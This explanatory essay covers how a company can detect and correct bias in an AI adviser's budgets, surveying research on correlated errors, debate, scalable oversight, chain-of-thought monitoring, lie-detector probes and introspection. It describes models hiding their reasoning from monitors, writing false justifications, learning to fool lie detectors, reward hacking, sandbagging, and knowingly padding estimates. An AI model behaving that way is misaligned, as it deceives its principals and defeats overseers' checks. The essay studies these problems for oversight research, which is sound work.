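If every agent on the market adds 8 to every budget, their budgets differ only by scattered mistakes, and neither the bounds nor the payment schemes can detect this shared bias. To find it, the principal needs outside information about the right budgets or the agents' leanings. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies a panel of named human experts whose conflicts of interest an auditor can verify. It proves that, for a given set of reports, outsiders who know only how many members lean each way can learn as much about the question as those who know each member's leaning. A company comparing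 AI agents has no verified record of their leanings.

Researchers can measure how much AI models' mistakes overlap by using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, using questions with four options. When two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different architectures.

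Some of this similarity may come from the questions, since some wrong options tempt almost anyone. The principal has the same problem either way, because such questions break the independence assumption just as shared training data would.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the paper's measure of similarity is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% if they were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is 0.46. The full version also uses the probabilities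 that the models give to each option.

Shared mistakes also distort marking. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B mark answers without seeing the correct ones. It passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge is independent.

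A 2026 benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, reports even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model just because the other models are weaker, but the 87% agreement on wrong answers suggests that shared mistakes also lowered the vote's accuracy.

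For forecasts, we can calculate how much additional opinions help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. If k forecasters have equally large errors with pairwise correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. At 0.2, in the middle of the range that the paper cites for people, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison between models and people is only approximate, because the human figures come from different research and part of any such correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

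### Use disagreement to find mistakes

Models still make different mistakes on many cases, and a principal can use those differences to decide what to check. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and then measured how improbable that answer was under a second model, the verifier. They scored the method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On MMLU, it averaged 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the answering model's own uncertainty. When the answering model is confidently wrong, its own uncertainty doesn't reveal the error, but a verifier that doesn't share the mistake can still assign the answer a low probability.

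On MMLU, verifiers of the same size from another model family worked as well as much stronger ones. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, stronger verifiers did better, probably because a verifier has to know facts that the answering model lacks. When two models with nearly equal accuracy had similar gaps in their knowledge, the score fell to 42%, worse than chance. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and every verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The tests therefore don't show whether the method works for a principal whose expert is already the strongest model available.

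Looking at where two experts disagree helps find mistakes, but it is a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose a company's AI and a second AI make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and each gets 100 wrong, 60 of them the same ones. They disagree on 80 cases, and the company's AI is wrong on half of those. But if the company assumed that the AIs were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, it would calculate from the 80 disagreements that its AI is wrong about 4% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. The other 60 mistakes are among the 920 cases where the AIs agree, so to estimate how many there are, the company also needs true answers for a random sample of those cases.

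## Check the expert's reasons instead of its conclusions

Comparing several experts cannot reveal a bias they all share, and the company still can't judge the budget of a novel project directly. But it can ask the AI to justify each budget and then check the justification. For example, the company may be able to check the price of one pump with a phone call even if a total of 508 is too hard to judge. The AI writes these reasons for the checker, unlike the working notes some models produce for themselves while reaching an answer.

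The quality of the expert's reasons can serve as a proxy for the quality of its decision, but only if biased decisions have to rely on worse reasons than unbiased ones.

### Proofs and step-by-step checking

The ideal case is a formal proof in mathematics. Finding one may be extremely hard, but a simple program can check that each line follows from the ones before it. Someone still has to confirm that the expert proved the right statement. For example, an engineer's proof that a simplified model of a bridge is safe may pass the program's check, but the real bridge could still fall down.

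Most expert advice comes with a looser argument, and the checker has to find any faulty step without a program. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. The dataset contains worked solutions in medicine, science, programming and other fields, with specialists' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Each model had to decide whether a solution was sound and, if it was flawed, name the error. The score for the verdict runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both passing flawed solutions and failing sound ones.

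| Material | Verdict score, best model | Named the real error, best model | Named the real error, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% |

A judge can reject a bad solution without finding what is wrong with it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. A judge like that may be relying on superficial signs of error, which a more capable expert could learn to avoid.

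The last row matters most for bias, because a biased expert's conclusions are often nearly right. Checkers did worst when the conclusion was correct and only the reasoning was faulty. Some of that difficulty may come from the material, since the human experts often disagreed with one another about these errors. The researchers used an AI model to decide whether two descriptions of an error matched. They also had models or specialists write many of the errors, so an expert's natural mistakes may look different.

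### Break the task into parts

Suppose the AI splits a novel project that needs 500 into 25 items of about 20 each. The company can price a single item fairly well, typically missing by 5. If those misses are independent, its estimate of the whole project will typically miss by 5 × √25 = 25 instead of 60. The company could then measure the AI's bias to within 4 by judging 185 projects instead of 899.

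The comparison would also approach the true bias of 8, as long as the company's item prices were right on average. If the company priced every item 3% too low, its estimate of the whole project would be 15 too low, and the measured bias would be 23 again.

The checker must also be able to judge whether the list contains the right items. The AI could include an item worth 8 that the project doesn't need, and every price on the list would still be correct.

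Some tasks have too many parts to check them all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows when a spot check is enough. Its example is an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The paper treats such a task as a long calculation that depends on a trusted source's answers to many small questions. The trusted source could be a human expert. The task is robust if changing a small share, ε, of the answers would not change the final result.

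In a robust task, the result can be wrong only if more than a share ε of the small answers are wrong. The AI commits to all its answers, and the protocol checks that they lead to the claimed result. The checker then compares a random sample of them with the trusted source. If ε is 5% and the result is wrong, a sample of 60 has less than a 5% chance of containing no wrong answers.

The AI might cheat by fitting each reply to the checker's earlier questions. Rewinding prevents this. The checker saves the AI's state once the AI has finished its work, asks one question, and restores the saved state before asking the next. The AI can't remember the earlier questions, so its replies can't depend on them.

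The method works even if the AI is trying to deceive, whereas debate needs at least one truthful AI. But the checker has to control the machine the AI runs on, and the guarantee fails if the AI can store notes anywhere the rewind doesn't reach. The task must also be robust.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, the task was to collect up to 67 million opinions from a small classifier, each based on six pixels, and report the majority view. The checker needed only about 76 of those opinions, although the AI's side took about 60 times as long as doing the calculation directly. This shows that checking can take little computation, but it doesn't test the method on a language model that is trying to cheat.

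A budget isn't robust in this sense, because changing any item changes the total. An AI that adds 1.6% to every item turns a total of 500 into 508. The method suits yes-or-no questions with a clear answer, such as whether the project needs more than 300. It also relies on the trusted source being correct. If the company's staff answer the small questions with a bias of their own, any result that follows from their answers will pass the check.

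### Research the reasons with the expert's help

A checker can also read the expert's argument and research it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

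The group with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than for right answers. Judging by their notes, this may be because many of them looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert toward the right answer.

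A smaller experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similar result. The model alone scored 75%, people who could chat with it scored 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The researchers note that these methods are simple, so the results are weak evidence against more elaborate ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people using a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants were most accurate when they sent the model no messages, and their accuracy fell as they sent more. The researchers suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

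A rough calculation shows that participants could have done this well by accepting the model's answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, without telling good arguments from bad ones. MMLU questions have four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the participants did without the model. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and it was right on 66% of those questions, its overall rate, they would score about 81%, more than the 75% they actually scored with its help. Their advantage over the model alone would come from things that they know and the model doesn't, so it would shrink as models improved. This explanation doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 experiment, where people had no time to read the story that the questions were about.

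### Written critiques

An expert who writes the only argument can also choose which true facts to include. Suppose five suppliers quote 84, 92, 100, 108 and 116 for the same equipment, and the AI expert cites only the three highest. Those average 108, while all five average 100. A checker who phones the three suppliers will confirm every figure. The checker can notice the problem only if they know there were other quotes or hear from someone who does.

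A critic can supply what the expert left out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model solve programming problems or visual puzzles. The same model, acting separately as a critic, then argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model judged the solution. For comparison, the judge also worked in a condition where it read the solver's arguments but no criticism. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

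| Solver and critic → judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked the solution itself, no critic | Judge checked the solution itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | +14 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | +14 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | +16 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | +1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0 | 67% | 53% |

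The first gain fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but it was still more than chance would explain. In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Those judges also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. So the checker must be able to follow up an objection, but doesn't have to find the error. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both kinds of task have answers that a judge can test on an example.

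The critic in these experiments was the same model as the solver, which is a problem for measuring bias. If the budget agent's honest estimate is that a project needs 508, a copy of it will probably accept that figure. The critics mostly erred in this way, accepting wrong solutions more often than they raised false objections to right ones.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and must object to each other's, while a person or a weaker model judges who is right. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. If it is, the judge only needs to recognise a flaw when a model points it out.

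Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known topic, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In another experiment, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

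This favors debate, but the debate group began about nine points below a coin toss and so had more room to improve. With roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, the gap between the final scores of 58% and 49% could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better and raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. It seems to have used the arguments to support that belief.

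People are also sensitive to how a debater presents a case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or create a lasting early impression. Neither side could add facts to the story.

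Each of 369 people judged one debate. Rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 14), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was reliable by itself. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary slanted argument may have less effect. However, training a model to win debates would also favor arguments that sway judges.

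The effects might cancel if both sides used the techniques equally well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring methods like debate by how much they favour an agent that tells the truth over one that deceives. This score is closer to what a principal needs to know than the judge's accuracy alone.

The strongest evidence that debate can help during training comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that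 the judge would accept.

In debate training, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every case, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 150 words or fewer prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably end in this kind of exploitation unless the designers restrict the players.

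Debate also relies on the honest side finding the flaw in time. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the mistake, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. For budgets, the company would have to make sure that one side really argued for a lower figure. If two copies of the budget agent debate 508 against 540, neither will argue for 500.

### Ask whether the question had an answer

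An expert may have no good reasons to give because they don't know the answer, and may still prefer a confident guess to admitting that. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models experts who want to appear competent. In their model, checking whether an expert's answers turn out right often fails to make uninformed experts admit they don't know. Checking whether the question was answerable can work, because only good experts can tell whether it was.

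In an example with made-up numbers, half of the experts are good, half are bad, and half of all yes-or-no questions are answerable. Good experts know which questions are answerable and the answers to those, while bad experts know neither.

Suppose the principal later learns only the right answer. A good expert who faces an unanswerable question knows no more about the answer than a bad expert does. If everyone in that position said "I don't know", only a third of them would be good experts, because good experts facing unanswerable questions make up a quarter of all cases and bad experts make up half. An expert who guesses has a 50% chance of being right and being taken for a good expert. Guessing is therefore better for an expert's reputation than honestly saying "I don't know", even if the expert is good.

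Now suppose the principal learns whether the question was answerable. A good expert would never claim to know the answer to an unanswerable question, so anyone who guesses at one reveals that they are bad. Good experts therefore admit ignorance when they should. Bad experts can't tell which kind of question they face, so either reply risks exposing them, and in this example they would say "I don't know" about half the time.

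The company could use this idea without knowing any right budgets. It could take a project whose cost depends mainly on one supplier's quote, delete the quote from the file and ask the AI for a budget. If the AI gives a firm figure, it is claiming knowledge that it can't have. This would detect false confidence, but the theory covers only experts who care about their reputation, so it would apply to an AI model only if the model had a similar incentive. An AI that admits ignorance at the right times could also still add 8 to all its other budgets.

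### Which biases a check of reasons can find

Whether the company finds an excess of 8 depends on how the AI justifies it. Here are four ways in which an AI could arrive at 508 for a project that needs 500:

| Source of the extra 8 | Check each step | Add a critic that argues for less |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 14 weeks of work at 4 a week, when the plan has 12 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Cites only the three highest of five genuine quotes | Misses it | Finds it, if the critic has the other quotes |
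| Adds 1.6% to each of 25 uncertain estimates | Misses it on a single project | Objects, but the checker can't tell who is right |
| Uses an outdated price list that the company also trusts | Misses it | Finds it only if the critic has newer prices |

Checking reasons works best on bias that depends on a false statement or on an omission that a rival can point out. It works badly on a small excess spread over many judgement calls. The company could find such an excess by comparing item prices over many projects, but only if its own prices were right on average. In the last row, the checker and the expert make the same mistake, so checking more carefully against the same list won't help.

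Reviewers who find one error also learn little about the remaining bias. If they trace 3 of the excess to miscounted weeks, the company can correct that 3, but what remains could be 5, 0 or negative.

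## Read an AI expert's reasoning and internal signals

A checker who reads an expert's stated reasons sees only what the expert chose to include, and with a human expert there is little else to look at. If the expert is an AI model, people with full access can also read the working notes it writes before it answers, measure the activity inside its network, and alter copies of it.

This could get round the main difficulty in measuring bias. The company can't work out the AI's bias from its budgets because a higher bias and lower needs would produce the same file. But suppose the company could see the AI's own estimate of what a project needs, q, and the AI then adds an amount p on purpose. If the estimate itself is off by h on average, then

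q = θ + h + e and a = q + p,

so the total bias is b = h + p. Subtracting q from the budget leaves p, and nobody needs to know the right budget. For example, if the AI's estimates are 3 too high on average and it adds 5 because it expects managers to cut its figures, its bias is 8 and a perfect reading would find 5. The other 3 is already inside the AI's estimate, and the company is no closer to measuring it.

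### False statements, lies and leanings

A statement can be false, like "the plan has 14 weeks of work" when it has 12. A model can also write a statement that it internally represents as false, which is close to lying. Or it can lean one way without representing anything it writes as false. If the expert is sincere, only this kind of leaning is bias as we use the term here.

| How the AI reaches 508 for a project that needs 500 | Does the AI hold 508 to be wrong? | What could reveal it |
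|---|---|---|
| Estimates 500, then adds 8 to be safe from cuts | Yes | Its working notes, or a lie detector |
| Misreads one supplier's quote | No | Its working notes, if someone checks them against the file |
| Always allows more for delays than the company would | No | A signal about the leaning itself |

Apart from some attempts to find a model's beliefs without labels, every detector starts from examples where its designers know the truth. The model usually knows the truth in these examples too, because they involve things like simple facts or details in the conversation. Every false statement in them is therefore also a lie, so a detector that learns to recognise either seems to recognise both. On a novel project, the AI can be wrong without lying. If it sincerely but wrongly estimates 508, its internal activity may contain no sign of the error.

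### The chain of thought

Many current models write a chain of thought, text that works through the problem, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* recommends reading this text when decisions are hard to supervise directly, and argues that it can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and answers alone. If the budget agent writes "needs about 500, but managers will trim it, so 508", the company can see that the agent added 8 to offset the expected cut.

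Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can work out particular facts about what a model is doing. To measure it, researchers need cases where they already know those facts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one way to create such cases, in which researchers change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and then test whether a monitor can infer what changed from the model's output. This adds a monitor to the paired test. The company could switch the supplier from the AI's maker to an unrelated firm, see the budget fall by 6, and check whether the monitor notices the maker's influence in the reasoning.

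*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Like other paired tests, these work on hard cases because they don't require knowing the right budget, but they cover only the influences that someone thought to vary. A monitor that reliably detects the maker's influence may still miss a tendency to budget too much for delays.

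*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. The leading models tested did well on both. If the notes contain every needed step, the extra 8 must appear somewhere in them, but the reader still has to recognise it as extra. "Allow 15% for delays" is complete and easy to follow, but a company that has never run such a project doesn't know whether 15% is too much.

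A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

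Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't always misleading. Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures. A monitor might therefore still be able to infer the hint's influence from the steps.

More text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Fluent explanations may have persuaded the monitor. Other tests have found that reading the reasoning helps.

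### Reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organisations, warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning was promising but might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, was still reassuring because it found that the leading models could do little to shape their reasoning text when told to.

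OpenAI's view had changed by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

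The trend probably extends beyond one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it does write. Better initial training on text improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase the second. These abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

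When an expert model is sincere, its ability to reach an answer without writing out its reasoning matters more than its ability to hide its reasoning. A model that can go straight from the project file to an answer of 508 leaves no reasoning to read, even if it isn't hiding anything.

Training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. The method improved monitoring on all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful. It needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But reasoning that predicts the answer very well can still contain the same excess as the answer.

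### Probes and lie detectors

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Its designers collect the activations for answers they know to be true or false, then fit a formula that turns those activations into a score between 0 and 1. They treat an answer as a lie if its score is above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

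Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a probe of this kind for Llama models. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. They count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier conversation contradicts it. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples, and it was very accurate on the rest, though adversarial wording could make it misclassify answers.

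This definition makes the labels reliable, but every lie the probe learns from contradicts a fact that the model has just read. An estimate of 508 for a novel project is not a lie of this kind, because nothing in the file contradicts it.

Even for lies, a probe can do much worse on new kinds of text. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation where Cundy and Gleave also work, tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They trained probes on other datasets and applied them to Cundy and Gleave's questions, using thresholds that caught 90% of the lies. To see what the probes' false-alarm rates would mean for the company, suppose the AI knowingly pads 100 of 1,000 budgets.

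| Model, and what the probe learned from | Honest answers flagged | Honest budgets flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, the same kind of examples | 0.3% | 3 | 97% |
| Llama, simple true and false facts | 14% | 126 | 42% |
| Qwen, conversations with pressure to lie (worst figure) | 67% | 603 | 13% |

The company could try to estimate the share of padded budgets, π, from the share that the probe flags, f. If the probe catches a share t of the padded budgets and wrongly flags a share u of the honest ones, then

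f = πt + (1 − π)u, so π = (f − u) / (t − u).

Suppose the probe flags 15% of novel budgets (f) and catches 90% of padded ones (t). If its false-alarm rate (u) is 0.3%, the AI pads about 16% of novel budgets. If u is 14%, the AI pads about 1%. Running the probe on more budgets makes f more precise but doesn't help estimate u, so more data can't remove the error from an unknown false-alarm rate, just as it can't remove the checker's average error. To find u on novel projects, the company needs some novel budgets that it knows to be honest. For those, it needs to know what the AI believed rather than the right figures, but the AI's beliefs may be just as hard to establish.

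### Training with a lie detector

Using a lie detector in training to make a model more honest risks teaching the model to fool the detector. Baker and colleagues saw this in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning that showed a plan to cheat, its reasoning changed to avoid setting off the monitor.

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct arrangement, in which the detector only helps to label the training data. It flags suspicious answers and sends them to an expensive reviewer who prefers the truth. A cheap reviewer marks the rest, and prefers a plausible lie. The researchers simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

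2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than 1 only if t is below one-third. We might therefore expect a detector that catches half of all lies to be good enough, but it wasn't.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the reward for each, so it can discover which lies get past the detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers that others wrote, so it has little chance to explore. It lied in under 25% of its answers at realistic detection rates. However, GRPO is usually the better way to train a model, so developers who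 chose DPO for safety would usually get a worse model.

The outcome also depended on a penalty for departing from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed GRPO's deception towards zero, while under a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty worked because the reference model was fairly honest. If the company's budget agent starts with a bias of 8, the same penalty would tend to preserve that bias.

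Many of the deceptive model's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters, with the same limit on how far training could move each model from its reference. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend held up well only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

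At lower detection rates, the larger models' reward models, which predict what reviewers will prefer, were better at learning the reviewers' preference for undetected lies. This could have made the larger models do worse, but the larger reference models lied less to begin with, which seems to have outweighed this effect. Rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as using an expensive reviewer, though building the detector still takes labelled examples.

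These results for lying are encouraging, with some reservations. A rate of 14% is still one answer in seven. Every training comparison was between a truth and a lie, which is much tidier than real data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that a monitor that reads the text would beat a probe on these questions, because the conversation always reveals the lie. They would like to test probes on conversations that don't reveal it.

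None of this training affects a bias that the expert holds sincerely. Even a perfect detector would pass the budget agent's honest answer of 508, and the cheap reviewer would then decide whether to reward it.

### Models that report their own tendencies

A more direct approach is to ask the model about its leanings. Models' own accounts are often unreliable, so in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give better ones. They made hundreds of copies of a model, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each copy a known tendency, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on all the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own tendency when asked. Further training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

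The copy that always picks the cheapest home isn't lying. Unlike a lie detector, the adapter learns from descriptions of such tendencies.

Researchers used AuditBench to test whether the adapter worked on tendencies of a different kind. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests. The models were trained not to confess these behaviours. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. With the adapter, it found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, the best result so far but only slightly ahead of the next-best tool, at 53%. The best tool that reads a model's internals reached 44%.

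Another model had learned 52 related ways to exploit flaws in an automated grading system. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but it never described the aim that connected them. A company might likewise learn that its AI pads travel budgets without learning what else it pads.

False reports are a bigger problem. The adapter often describes one of the tendencies it was trained on in models that have none of them. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, it reported underperformance in 33% of answers, compared with 16% for models with other hidden behaviours. If the company thought there was a one-in-ten chance that its AI underperformed on purpose, one such report would raise that to only about one in five.

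The adapter also did worse on tendencies that were there from the start. When the researchers planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22–26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they made all the copies from, the rate fell to 8–10%. Without the adapter the rate was zero, so some of the ability carries over.

The budget agent's bias could well be of this kind, and a description such as "I budget generously" wouldn't give its size. The company could try to train an adapter that reports a number. It would make copies of its agent, train them to add 0, 10 or 20 to the agent's budgets, and train the adapter to report the amount added. The company wouldn't need to know the right budgets, but every copy would also have the agent's original bias of 8, including the copy labeled 0. The adapter would therefore learn to report how far a copy had moved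 from the agent, and by that measure the correct report for the agent itself would be 0.

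## Correct the expert with an imperfect measure of its bias

The company can measure the AI's whole bias, with some error, using a sample of true answers or its own estimates. In the standard model, this measure is enough to correct the AI by training, and the error in the measure determines how much bias remains. The company can't reliably measure the whole bias by reading the AI's reasoning and internals.

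### Penalise every extra dollar

The AI would like to set a budget of θ + b, and its loss is the squared distance from that figure. Call the company's estimate of the bias b̂. In training, the company adds a reward of

−2 × b̂ × a,

which costs the AI a little for every dollar in the budget a. If the AI goes d below its favourite figure, it gives up d² but avoids 2b̂d in penalties. The net gain, 2b̂d − d², is largest when d = b̂, so the AI chooses

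a = θ + b − b̂.

The penalty doesn't contain θ, so the company needs to estimate the bias but not the right budget for any project. The remaining bias equals the error in that estimate. The penalty doesn't change the AI's scattered mistakes, so the loss is (b − b̂)² + σ².

The company could also leave the AI unchanged and subtract b̂ from every budget. This works as well as the penalty if the AI doesn't react to the deduction. But an expert who cares about the final figure and knows about the deduction will add it to the next request, whereas the penalty changes what the expert gains by asking for more.

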